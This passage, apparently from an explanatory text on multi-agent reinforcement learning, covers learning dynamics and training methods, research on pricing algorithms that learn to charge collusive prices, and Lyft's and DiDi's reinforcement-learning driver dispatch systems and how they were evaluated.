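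Simple learners may never settle there. Let $x$ be the matcher's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and let $y$ be the same quantity for the opponent. The matcher's expected payoff is $xy$ and the opponent's is $-xy$. Suppose each player repeatedly takes a small step of size $\eta$ in the direction that raises its own payoff:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - \eta x$$

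If both players favor heads, the matcher moves further towards heads and the opponent moves towards tails. Once the opponent favors tails, the matcher follows, and the opponent turns back towards heads. Each round multiplies $x^2 + y^2$ by $1 + \eta^2$, so the players drift away from the equilibrium as they circle it. Smaller steps slow this drift but don't reverse it. With $\eta = 0.1$, a circuit takes about 63 rounds and leaves the players 37 percent further from the equilibrium.

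### What each agent has to observe

A single controller can choose every agent's actions so that the agents don't have to keep adapting to each other. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, notes that the controller's problem grows exponentially with the number of agents. For example, ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions. Most methods therefore let each agent choose its own action. These methods differ in how much information they need.

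| Method | Information used in training | Information used in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | The agent's own observations, actions and rewards | The agent's own observations |
| Centralized critic | The full state and every agent's action | The agent's own observations |
| Value decomposition | The team's reward and every agent's observations and actions | The agent's own observations |
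| Multi-agent PPO with shared parameters | The full state and the pooled experience of all agents | The agent's own observations |
| LOLA | The other agent's policy and payoffs, or estimates of them | The state, such as both players' last moves |
| Mean-field learning | The state and the average action of the agent's neighbors | The state and the neighbors' latest average action |

In *independent learning*, each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of its environment. This method needs the least information and is often the only option when the agents belong to competitors, but the usual convergence proofs don't apply. Each agent's exploration also adds noise to the others' data, and stored experience becomes outdated as the other agents change.

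### Centralized training with decentralized execution

Many teams train their agents in a simulator, where they can record everything. Centralized training uses the full record to train the agents, and each agent then acts on its own observations. Agent $i$'s policy is $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$, where $o_i$ is what the agent observes and $a_i$ is its action. During training, a second function called a *critic* estimates $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, the total reward agent $i$ can expect after all the agents take those actions in state $s$. These estimates guide changes to the policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the critic can use information the agents will lack later because the critic is not needed after training.

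In the earlier airport example, a driver agent that didn't see the coupons had to revise its estimate of the chance of a request when the coupon algorithm changed. A critic that sees the coupons keeps separate estimates, 80 percent with a coupon and 40 percent without, and doesn't have to revise either. The driver agent's best policy can still change, because the agent acts without seeing the coupons.

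A critic can also help to divide credit for a shared reward. COMA, one of the methods that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists under this heading, compares the action an agent took with the average over its alternatives, while holding everyone else's actions fixed:

$$A_i = Q(s, a_1, \dots, a_N) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid o_i)\, Q(s, a_i', a_{-i})$$

An agent that did nothing useful while its teammates succeeded gets no credit, since the team would have done as well whatever it chose.

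Centralized training requires someone who can collect data from all the agents. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) notes that this may not be feasible in fully distributed systems or where privacy matters. Rival companies also have little reason to pool their data. If simulated partners behave differently from the real ones, the critic will also have trained the policy to cooperate with the wrong partners.

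### Value decomposition

*Value decomposition* applies to teams with a single shared reward. Each agent learns its own function $Q_i(o_i, a_i)$, and training adjusts these functions so that together they predict the team's total reward. A method called VDN adds them up:

$$Q_{\text{total}} = \sum_i Q_i(o_i, a_i)$$

QMIX allows more complicated combinations, as long as raising any $Q_i$ never lowers the total. Under either rule, if each agent picks the action with the highest $Q_i$, the team picks the joint action with the highest $Q_{\text{total}}$ without communicating.

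This fails when the best action for one agent depends on what another does. Suppose two warehouse robots can each lift a heavy crate or do one of two light tasks. They earn 5 if they lift together, lose 10 if only one lifts, and otherwise earn 0. While the robots choose among these three actions at random, lifting earns (5 − 10 − 10)/3 = −5 on average and a light task earns (−10 + 0 + 0)/3 = −3.3. VDN therefore scores lifting lower, and the robots learn to choose light tasks. QMIX cannot represent these rewards exactly either, because it ranks a robot's actions in the same order whatever the other robot does.

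### Multi-agent PPO with shared parameters

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used algorithm that limits how far a policy can move in one update. It compares the new probability of an action with the old one, $\rho = \pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid o_i)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid o_i)$, and maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

Here $A$ measures how much better the action turned out than expected, and "clip" keeps $\rho$ between the two limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if an action did better than expected and its probability was 0.50, raising that probability above 0.60 does not increase the objective any further. MAPPO, the multi-agent version, uses a centralized critic to estimate the expected outcome when computing $A$.

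Small updates also reduce how much each agent must adapt to the others, but the changes multiply across agents. If ten agents each make their chosen action 1.2 times as likely, the joint action becomes about 6.2 times as likely.

Designers often give all the agents a single network, which receives each agent's own observation and returns that agent's action, so every agent's experience trains the same parameters. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) compared shared and separate networks in StarCraft, a video game in which teams of units fight each other. Agents with a shared network won more often on all ten maps reported. The difference was small on easy maps (100 percent of games against 99.1 percent on one), but on one harder map, agents with a shared network won 90.6 percent of games, compared with 13.0 percent for agents with separate networks.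 Researchers used a shared network for the agents that set speed limits on a highway near Nashville.

Sharing one network suits agents with the same job. Two agents with identical observations have identical action probabilities, so they may struggle to take different roles unless the designers add an identifying number to each agent's input. A fault in the shared network also affects every agent at once.

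### Learning that anticipates another learner

LOLA, short for *learning with opponent-learning awareness*, takes account of how another agent will learn. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of two agents' policies. An ordinary learner improves $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ as if $\theta_2$ were fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is about to take an ordinary learning step of size $\eta$, and it maximizes its own payoff after that step:

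$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \eta \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)\big)$$

In matching pennies, the opponent's next step would take $y$ to $y - \eta x$, so the matcher maximizes $x(y - \eta x) = xy - \eta x^2$. The direction of improvement is now $y - 2\eta x$ instead of $y$. The extra term pulls $x$ back towards zero, since the opponent would learn to exploit a lean towards heads. If both players account for each other's next step in this way, with $\eta = 0.1$ and the same step size for their own updates, their distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 1.5 percent per round, so they spiral inwards instead of outwards. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) reports this difference in a repeated version of the game, where ordinary learners failed to converge and LOLA agents reached 50 percent heads.

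The same paper tested agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player always gains in the current round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Ordinary learners ended up defecting. LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move, because rewarding cooperation leads the other agent to learn to cooperate.

LOLA needs the other agent's parameters, or a model of them built from its behavior, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains. It also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this behavior "arrogant" and notes that it can push agents away from stable solutions they have already reached. The assumption fits a system's users even less well, because people do not learn by gradient steps of a known size.

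### Mean-field approximation

With hundreds of agents, even a centralized critic has too many inputs. *Mean-field* methods replace an agent's neighbors with one average neighbor. They first assume that the value of a joint action is an average of pairwise effects between agent $i$ and each of its $n$ neighbors, and then replace the neighbors' separate actions with their mean, $\bar{a}_i$:

$$Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} Q_i(s, a_i, a_k) \approx Q_i(s, a_i, \bar{a}_i)$$

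*Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has each agent learn a best response to the average action of its neighbors, and recomputes that average as the policies change. Fifty neighbors with two actions each have about $10^{15}$ joint actions, but their average action is a single number, the share that chose one of the two.

Averaging the neighbors' actions loses the information about which neighbor did what. *Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) assumes that all agents are interchangeable, much as Lyft's matching system models its drivers as identical. An agent that sees only some of its neighbors also has to estimate the average. *Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention* (2023) addresses this problem by learning which neighbors matter most.

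Delay is another difficulty, because agents choose their actions using the average action from the previous round, as *Hypernetwork-based approach for optimal composition design in partially controlled multi-agent systems* (2025) points out. Suppose a trip to the airport is worthwhile only if fewer than half of the drivers go. If 20 percent went last time, every driver may go this time, and then none will go the next. Adding randomness to the drivers' choices reduces these swings but also leads to some poor decisions.

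### What theory guarantees

The guarantees depend on how the agents' rewards are related. In a two-player *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is the other's loss. All equilibria give the same payoffs, and when the game is a single table of payoffs, linear programming finds an equilibrium efficiently. If both players use algorithms whose average regret goes to zero, their average play approaches equilibrium even while their current policies keep cycling. That may not help the users of a deployed system, who deal with its current policy. The guarantee also doesn't extend beyond two players, because any two-player game can be made zero-sum by adding a passive third player who absorbs the gains and losses.

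In a *potential* game, a single function $\Phi$ changes by the same amount as any agent's payoff when that agent alone changes its policy. A team with a shared reward is the simplest case. In a finite potential game, agents that improve one at a time raise $\Phi$ with every move, so they cannot cycle and must stop at an equilibrium. Agents that move simultaneously can still overshoot if their steps are too large. The equilibrium may also be poor. For example, when both warehouse robots do light tasks, neither gains by lifting alone, although they would earn 5 by lifting together.

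Most deployed systems are *general-sum* games, in which interests partly conflict, as when creators compete for a recommender's promotion. If the numbers of players and actions are finite, an equilibrium always exists, but there may be several with very different payoffs, and no general result guarantees that learners will reach any of them. Finding an equilibrium is also hard, even for two players. The problem is complete for a class called PPAD, so an efficient algorithm for it would efficiently solve every problem in the class, and most complexity theorists doubt that such an algorithm exists. Algorithms with vanishing average regret do reach a weaker condition on average, in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action throughout.

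Chalkiadakis, Akasiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling*, review such problems and argue that real systems should not necessarily have to converge to an equilibrium. Researchers often have to run the learners to see how they behave.

### Pricing algorithms that learn to charge more

Pricing is a general-sum game that affects customers, who aren't players. Each seller's reward is its own profit, and none of these rewards includes customers' losses.

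Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers that repeatedly set prices at the same time. Each used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of every price $p$ in every state $s$. After earning a profit $r$ and reaching a new state $s'$, the algorithm updates one cell:

$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[r + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

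Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\delta$ the discount factor. The state was the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices, each table had 225 states and 3,375 cells. The algorithms began by choosing prices at random and gradually stopped exploring. They could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues measured sellers' profits on a scale where 0 percent is the profit at the equilibrium of a single round and 100 percent is the profit of a monopoly. Across a wide range of learning settings, the sellers reached 70 to 90 percent. The average was 85 percent in the main experiment, which had two sellers, 64 percent with three sellers, and 56 percent with four. When the algorithms had no memory of past prices or gave little weight to future profit, they set almost competitive prices.

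Calvano and colleagues then forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single round. Its rival responded by cutting its own price, from 1.78 to about 1.54 in a typical case, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money for the first seller in more than 95 percent of cases. The researchers concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish undercutting, and they called the result collusion.

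### Familiar partners and strangers

Agents that learn together can settle on a convention that works only with each other. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but a driver who has learned one is dangerous among drivers who have learned the other. Agents trained together also gain little experience of situations that their partners never create.

When Calvano and colleagues paired each trained selling algorithm with a new partner, the profit measure fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent. The algorithms kept learning and recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

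Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test with learning switched off. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market and measured prices on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly). Prices averaged 0.669 when sellers faced their original partner and 0.134 when they faced a stranger. The average was still only 0.138 when the strangers had each learned to charge the same price. The problem was therefore that strangers lacked a shared way of getting back to that price from unfamiliar prices, not that they had learned different prices.

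Sellers that use different kinds of algorithm can fail to coordinate on high prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two sellers run by language models settled on high prices after about 195 rounds on average. When a language model was paired with a trained Q-learner, the two did not settle within 1,000 rounds in any of ten runs, and prices drifted down. However, *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reports that unequal pricing technology can increase collusion, so variety among algorithms does not reliably prevent it.

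Customers gain when sellers fail to coordinate, but the same failure among automated cars could cause accidents. A policy's good score with its training partners is evidence of how well the group works together, so developers have to test the policy with partners from separate training runs to learn what it can do individually.

### Whether the algorithms punish each other

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced both the high prices and the response to a forced cut, but they dispute that the response is a punishment. In 960 of 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its price even when the researchers forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 914 pairs, every possible starting point led to the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so prices would return there after any disturbance, whether or not the algorithms had learned to deter anything.

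Calvano and colleagues had noticed the same return of prices from almost any starting point. They argue that it is not merely mechanical, because after a small forced price cut, both sellers cut further before raising prices again, which would be odd if prices simply moved straight back. This counts against the simplest mechanical explanation, but prices following a fixed path back could also pass through low levels.

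Researchers disagree more sharply over whether a seller could profit by departing from the pattern. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best response to each partner's fixed policy and found that it raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Calvano and colleagues had reported an average loss of only 0.2 percent from not playing the best response, and wrote that even a smart opponent could hardly exploit the algorithms. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that earlier calculation checked only single price changes, although the 2020 paper by Calvano and colleagues describes it as a comparison with the best response. Training length explains part of the gap, since the gain was 10.4 percent in five pairs trained until their policies stabilized.

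Customers pay the high price under either explanation, but the remedy may differ. If the pattern survives only because no seller has tried the profitable deviation, a seller with a better algorithm could break it.

### Learning time and robustness

At the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tested, the algorithms took about 850,000 rounds to stabilize, or 97 years if prices change once an hour. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged this problem but noted that prices begin to rise well before learning ends and that firms could train their algorithms in advance. However, the test with new partners suggests that only some of this training would carry over.

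In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested whether newer algorithms learn faster, using soft actor-critic. This method represents policies and values with neural networks, so each observation also updates the estimates for similar prices. The algorithms could reach high prices within 50,000 rounds, or about six years at one round an hour, much sooner than older algorithms. In 36 percent of cases, learned punishments made a one-round deviation unprofitable, and Frick describes these prices as mutual best responses. However, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's objection to one-round tests applies here too.

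Some results depend on how the simulation is set up. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of possible prices from 15 to 100 without training for longer, their price measure fell from 0.64 to 0.24. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70 percent with 100 prices, but they kept training until the algorithms stabilized. When a seller entered and left the market at random, the gain fell below 60 percent. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) had sellers update their prices at random times and found that Q-learners colluded less when they rarely updated simultaneously.

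Most of these studies measure prices after exploration has ended, but a system that learns online never stops exploring. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) finds that sellers that keep exploring move back and forth between high and low prices. It proposes measuring the share of time that prices are high, which is closer to what customers experience.

### German gas stations

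The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for gas stations became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that stations with local competitors increased their margins after adopting the software, while stations without competitors did not. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. This pattern suggests weaker competition, because better demand prediction alone should also have helped stations without competitors.

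Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, report in a summary with the same title that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent overall and by almost 40 percent in small markets where every station adopted. In those markets, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. An earlier version by Assad put the overall effect at 9 percent and the effect in two-station markets at 28 percent.

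The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behavior, such as more frequent price changes or faster reactions to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures shifted within four weeks, which was true of about 20 percent of stations. Stations that adopt may also differ from the rest, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as an indirect measure of whether headquarters supported adoption. This works only if headquarters did not change something else that affects margins at the same time.

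It is also unclear whether separate learners caused the increase. Software companies disclose little about their algorithms. Clark and Ershov say competing stations may have bought the same product, in which case one supplier could have coordinated their prices. Frick points out that German margins rose over a couple of years, far faster than they would with simulated Q-learners changing prices hourly.

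Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, had records of which algorithm each Swedish station used from 2021 to 2023, so there was no need to guess which stations had adopted AI. Only a handful had, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. This shows that adoption by itself need not raise margins. It doesn't contradict the German result, which depends on all the stations in a small market adopting.

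Researchers still disagree about the wider evidence. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices "substantial", citing the German study and work on online retailers. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* describes the threat to social welfare as still debated. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software gas stations use, to find out whether rivals run the same algorithm or separate ones.

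## Matching drivers and riders at Lyft

In 2021 Lyft added reinforcement learning to the algorithm that assigns drivers to riders, and let the new part keep learning while in use. The system makes hundreds of millions of matches a year.

### Why the nearest driver can be the wrong choice

The simplest rule sends each rider the closest free driver. Azagirre and colleagues give an example in which this rule makes the total pickup time longer than necessary. At 6:00 Rider 1 requests a ride, with Driver A three minutes away and Driver B two minutes away. At 6:01 Rider 2, who is five minutes from B and ten from A, also requests a ride. The rule has already sent B to Rider 1, so A must drive ten minutes to Rider 2. The two pickups take 12 minutes in total, but would have taken 8 if A had gone to Rider 1 and B to Rider 2.

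Long pickups do the most harm when drivers are scarce. A driver who spends ten minutes reaching each rider serves fewer riders per hour, which leaves fewer drivers free and makes later pickups even longer. Researchers call this spiral a "wild goose chase".

Lyft therefore gathers all open requests and free drivers every few seconds and assigns the whole batch at once. Each possible pair of rider $i$ and driver $j$ has a weight $w_{ij}$, and $a_{ij}$ is 1 if the system makes that match and 0 if it does not. The system solves

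$$\max_a \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,a_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i a_{ij} \le 1 \ \text{for every } j, \qquad \sum_j a_{ij} \le 1 \ \text{for every } i$$

The constraints limit each driver to one rider and each rider to one driver. Standard algorithms solve this assignment problem quickly, and engineers can change the system's priorities by changing the weights.

Batching alone would not have fixed the example, because Rider 2 appears a minute later and a batch lasts only seconds. A longer batch finds better pairs, but riders then wait longer to learn who is coming. (Lyft can also swap a driver to another rider after making a match.)

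The choice of weights matters more. The Chinese ride company DiDi originally used pickup distance as the weight, with shorter distances scoring higher. Qin, Tang and colleagues explain in *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning* why DiDi did not use the fare instead. When riders outnumber drivers, a system that maximizes fares serves the most expensive trips first and may repeatedly pass over the same short trips. Neither weight accounts for what the driver can earn after the trip ends.

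### The value of a driver's location

Lyft began the project in early 2020, when the pandemic had upset the balance between riders and drivers. Smaller shocks followed, including stimulus payments, new variants of the virus and jumps in gas prices. Azagirre and colleagues concluded that Lyft's algorithms had to adapt to sudden changes and to differences between neighborhoods, and that they had to keep working during a long shortage of drivers, when matching is hardest.

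The new algorithm estimates a value function $V(s)$, the money an average driver at a given place and time will go on to earn with Lyft. If two drivers log on in Oakland at 7 a.m. and earn \$300 and \$150 before logging off, the value of being in Oakland at 7 a.m. is \$225.

Lyft uses this function to score each possible trip, and the score becomes the weight $w_{ij}$ in the assignment problem:

$$\text{score} = r + (1-p)\left(\gamma^{d}\, V(\text{destination}) - V(\text{origin})\right)$$

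Here $r$ is the expected fare, $p$ is the chance of a cancellation, $d$ is the length of the trip and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The part in parentheses is the change in the driver's future earnings from being in a different place at a later time. It is multiplied by $1-p$ because the driver only moves if the trip takes place.

Take a driver in Oakland, where the value is \$225, and a trip with an expected fare of \$20, a cancellation chance of 0.1 and a discount over the trip of 0.95. If the destination is worth \$240, the score is

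$$20 + 0.9\,(0.95 \times 240 - 225) = 22.7$$

If the destination is worth \$180, the score is

$$20 + 0.9\,(0.95 \times 180 - 225) = -28.6$$

A match with a negative weight lowers the total, so under the published formula the system would leave the driver free instead of making the second match. That match would break even if its destination were worth about \$213. A trip to a place worth the same as Oakland scores only 9.9, because the discount lowers the destination's value to account for the driver's time.

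If two riders in the same place would pay the same fare, the formula gives lower priority to the one going to a neighborhood where drivers earn less. Fewer drivers then end up in that neighborhood, which could make service there worse. Lyft's published results are averages across riders, so they don't show whether this happened.

### Learning from every trip

Lyft updates the value function continuously, using a step size $\alpha$:

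$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma^{d}\, V(s') - V(s)\right)$$

Here $s$ is the driver's current state and $s'$ is the next one. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the first trip in the example raises the value of the origin from \$225 to \$227.30.

Idle drivers lower the value of a location because they earn nothing in the four seconds before the next matching cycle. Each update is tiny, but they add up. Suppose the discount of 0.95 applies to a 20-minute trip, and 100 drivers wait in one place for ten minutes without a request. Their updates alone would cut the location's value from \$225 to about \$174, and the system would start to favor trips that take drivers elsewhere.

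Lyft estimates the value of each state by adding up weighted values for map squares, times of day, vehicle types and combinations of these, rather than storing a separate number for every state. A trip from one block therefore also changes the estimates for nearby blocks. Azagirre and colleagues considered neural networks too opaque for such a critical system.

In Miami, the estimated value of a driver rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce. It stayed higher for several days and then returned to normal.

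Letting the algorithm learn during use also created risks. An early version recommended poor matches in enough cases to matter because it did not account for some complications of the real market. The algorithm also responds to changes made by Lyft's other teams, so many of those teams had to agree before the launch.

### DiDi's offline systems

DiDi had used driver values in matching for several years, but it learned them from stored data. Qin and colleagues describe a table with a value for each map hexagon and time of day. In *A Deep Value-network Based Approach for Multi-Driver Order Dispatching*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2021) replaced the table with a neural network that also takes in local supply and demand. They penalized the network for giving similar states sharply different values, since a large dispatch system can amplify such errors.

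After training a value function, DiDi kept it fixed for an extended period, such as a week. INFORMS, the operations research society, gave DiDi a prize in 2019. Its account of the prize, *Increasing ride-share efficiency*, reports that in 20 Chinese cities the share of requests that received a response, the share of trips completed and total driver income each rose by up to 2 percent.

DiDi then built its own online learner. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which matches drivers with riders every two seconds and updates its values every ten. It started running in one large city outside China in late December 2021. Lyft and DiDi launched their systems within weeks or months of each other, and each company describes its own as the first of its kind.

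DiDi's online learner starts with all its values at zero, so it relies more on fares early in the day and more on learned values later. In the settings tuned for one city, the weight on the fare fell from 0.43 at the start of the day to 0.008 at the end.

Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues also compared online and offline learning by simulating three days in each of three cities. Online learning raised the share of completed trips by 3.6, 1.6 and 5.5 percent over a system that minimized pickup distance. An offline neural network raised it by 2.5, 1.1 and 5.2 percent, and drivers earned slightly more with it in the city with the most cancellations. In these simulations, most of the gain came from considering future earnings, and online learning added less.

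### Why an ordinary A/B test fails

An ordinary A/B test would assign half the riders to the new algorithm and half to the old one. The results are misleading when both groups share drivers. Suppose 100 riders, 50 in each group, compete for 60 drivers, and the new algorithm's only effect is to claim drivers sooner for its own group. If 36 of its riders get a car and 24 of the others do, the new algorithm appears to produce 50 percent more trips, although the city still completes 60 in total.

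Comparing the groups can also understate the improvement if the new algorithm spreads drivers more evenly around the city, because riders in both groups then benefit.

Statisticians call this problem *interference*. According to *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021), the resulting bias can be as large as the effect a company is trying to measure. Another Lyft paper, *Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms* (2021), says simple estimates can differ from the true effect by an order of magnitude. In that project, Lyft did split drivers into two groups to compare an old and a new incentive scheme, then corrected the results by estimating what supply would have been if every driver had belonged to the same group.

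### Lyft's switchback experiment

For the matching algorithm, Lyft used a switchback experiment, which turned the new system on and off for a whole region at a time. Azagirre and colleagues explain the design with one-hour blocks:

1. In the first week, a random draw decides whether the new algorithm is on or off in the first hour.
2. The second hour gets the opposite setting. A new draw decides the third hour, the fourth gets the opposite of that, and so on.
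3. In the second week, every hour gets the opposite of its setting in the first week, so that a Friday evening with the algorithm on has a Friday evening with it off for comparison.
4. Each region has its own draws, and the analysts discard data from just before and just after each switch.

One-hour blocks were too short. The algorithm can move drivers downtown only by giving them riders who are going there, so most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch. Lyft therefore needed blocks of more than four hours. A week contains 168 one-hour blocks but fewer than 42 of the longer ones, so the team had to run the experiment longer to get a reliable result.

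Lyft ran the experiment across all its regions and reported these changes:

| Measure | Change with the new algorithm |
|---|---|
| Requests for which Lyft found no driver | −13% |
| Requests that riders canceled | −3% |
| Completed rides with a five-star rating | +1% |
| Extra revenue per year | More than \$30 million |

The percentages are relative, so if 10 in 100 requests had previously found no driver, 8.7 would now find none. All the figures come from Lyft, and nearly all the people who reported them worked there. The first three are experimental measurements. The revenue figure and the claim of "millions of additional rides" a year are estimates from Lyft's internal models, which extend the experimental results to a full year.

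Behdin and colleagues present Lyft's results as evidence for learning after deployment, but the experiment compared the new algorithm only with Lyft's earlier matching, which ignored future earnings. The results therefore can't separate the benefit of learning online from the benefit of considering future earnings. Separating the two would have required testing a third algorithm with a value function trained offline.

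Switchbacks also miss slow effects, such as drivers changing their working hours. When DiDi alternated its online learner with its standard algorithm every three hours in five cities, total driver income rose by 1.3 percent on average. After the full launch in one city, Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues compared that city with 36 nearby ones and estimated an improvement of about 5.3 percent in a combined performance measure. They attribute part of the difference to switchbacks understating long-term effects, but also mention seasonal and other market changes. The measures and cities differed too, so the figures are not directly comparable.

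*Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) points out that several product teams may be testing changes in the same market at once, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of each change.

### What the single-driver model leaves out

Lyft treats each driver as an agent in the same single-agent Markov decision process, because a single controller for all drivers would have to choose among far too many joint actions. The assignment step then prevents two drivers from getting the same rider.

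The assignment step does not coordinate where drivers end up. If the airport is worth \$240 to one driver, the system scores 50 simultaneous trips there as if each driver would find \$240 worth of work. The state includes local supply and demand, but the airport's value falls only after the drivers arrive and start to wait.

*RideGym* (2026), which proposes a standard interface for ride-sharing research, notes that treating every vehicle as an independent learner is simple but leads to weak coordination. This criticism applies only partly to Lyft, because its drivers share one value function and are matched in one central step.

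The "agents" in the model also make no decisions. Qin and colleagues describe an action as something the system imposes on the driver. Real drivers can refuse a trip, use a rival's app or go home, and each choice causes a different problem.

Qin and colleagues wrote that DiDi's incentives meant drivers seldom declined a trip, but *ALIGN-HOLD* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in many sequences of offers in DiDi's ride-hailing data, drivers did not respond to most of the offers. Some drivers may have missed the notification. Lyft's formula includes the chance of cancellation, and DiDi's online learner multiplies each score by the chance that the trip will be completed. These predictions can go out of date if drivers learn to turn down certain trips. The platform may also react to drivers' behavior. For example, DiDi's newest system in Brazil delays offers more often in groups with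 a history of low acceptance.

**Different plans.** An average value can be wrong for a particular driver. The \$225 value for Oakland averages a driver who will earn \$300 and one who will earn \$150. The formula scores a \$20 trip to the \$180 neighborhood at −28.6, but a driver who lives there and wants to make one last trip home would gladly take it, because future earnings there no longer matter to that driver.

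Lyft's value function counts only earnings from Lyft. If a driver also uses Uber, a neighborhood with a low value in Lyft's model may still be a good place to wait. A driver listed as idle in Lyft's system may also be about to accept an Uber trip. If Uber's algorithm changes where it sends drivers, Lyft's value estimates will adjust only after the effects show up in Lyft's own data.

**Learning the system.** The Lyft paper on incentives mentions drivers who chase surge prices, which are temporary fare increases in areas with too few cars. Experienced drivers advise against this. If many drivers head for the same area, they may arrive after the shortage has ended. Lyft's matching algorithm then lowers the area's value because too many cars are idle, which changes the trips it offers there. In the incentive experiment, the bias from such behavior was small compared with the interference that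 Lyft had corrected, but this comparison does not measure how much drivers adapt over months.

The evidence on pay is also limited. Lyft reports better earning opportunities but gives no figure for driver earnings in its main results. DiDi's 1.3 percent is a rise in total income, not hourly pay. If better matching eventually attracted 2 percent more driver hours and total income rose by 1.3 percent, hourly pay would fall by about 0.7 percent. Qin and colleagues leave out this effect by assuming that the number of drivers and their hours are fixed.

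### Ride-hailing systems since 2021

Uber also uses a driver value function, now in more than 400 cities, but trains it offline. *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a neural network that the company retrains every week. Uber agrees that its market keeps changing, but it puts stability first and considers live learning and experimentation difficult because its decisions affect how people move. If the network's predictions get worse, the matching system automatically relies on them less. In switchback experiments, rider cancellations fell by 2.2 percent. Uber now also uses the value function to match and position self-driving cars. This removes refusals by human drivers, but Uber can still send too many cars to one place.

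*EXHOLD* (Liu, Wan and Lu, 2026) describes DiDi's recent work in Brazil on when to offer a trip. A contextual bandit can delay an offer to a particular driver in case a better match appears. Its reward is +1 for a completed trip, with a penalty for cancellations that is larger when the passenger cancels. Other terms in the reward discourage unnecessary delays. DiDi also limits how often the system may delay pairs that would have led to a completed trip.

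Zhang and colleagues replaced this hand-built reward with a learned one. They compared completed and failed matches with the same request, the same driver or similar local conditions, and trained a model to score the completed match higher. DiDi then used this model as the reward to train the policy in a simulator. The learned reward is still a proxy because a completed trip can be unpleasant.

The researchers also excluded cases where the outcome seemed to reveal little about the quality of the match, such as failed trips with short pickups and short waits. In a live test without this filter, driver income fell by 0.37 percent. The full system raised driver income by 0.64 percent in a 28-day test that ended in June 2026, and DiDi now uses it in its Brazilian market.

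*GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) reports a larger change to DiDi's matching. The model takes in a batch of riders and drivers and pairs them one at a time, removing each matched rider and driver before choosing the next pair. It learns mainly by imitating past matches that led to completed trips, so its training is closer to supervised learning than to reinforcement learning. If the model fails or takes too long, DiDi falls back on its older matching engine.

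These live tests used different cities, periods and baselines, so their results are only roughly comparable:

| System | Learning | Trip completion | Driver income | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiDi's online dispatcher | Online | +0.42% | +1.34% | Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues |
| Uber's value function | Offline, retrained weekly | No figure given | +0.52% | Uber |
| ALIGN-HOLD | Offline, in a simulator | +0.57% | +0.64% | Zhang and colleagues |
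| GenMatch | Offline, from past matches | +3.86% | +2.99% | Liu and colleagues |

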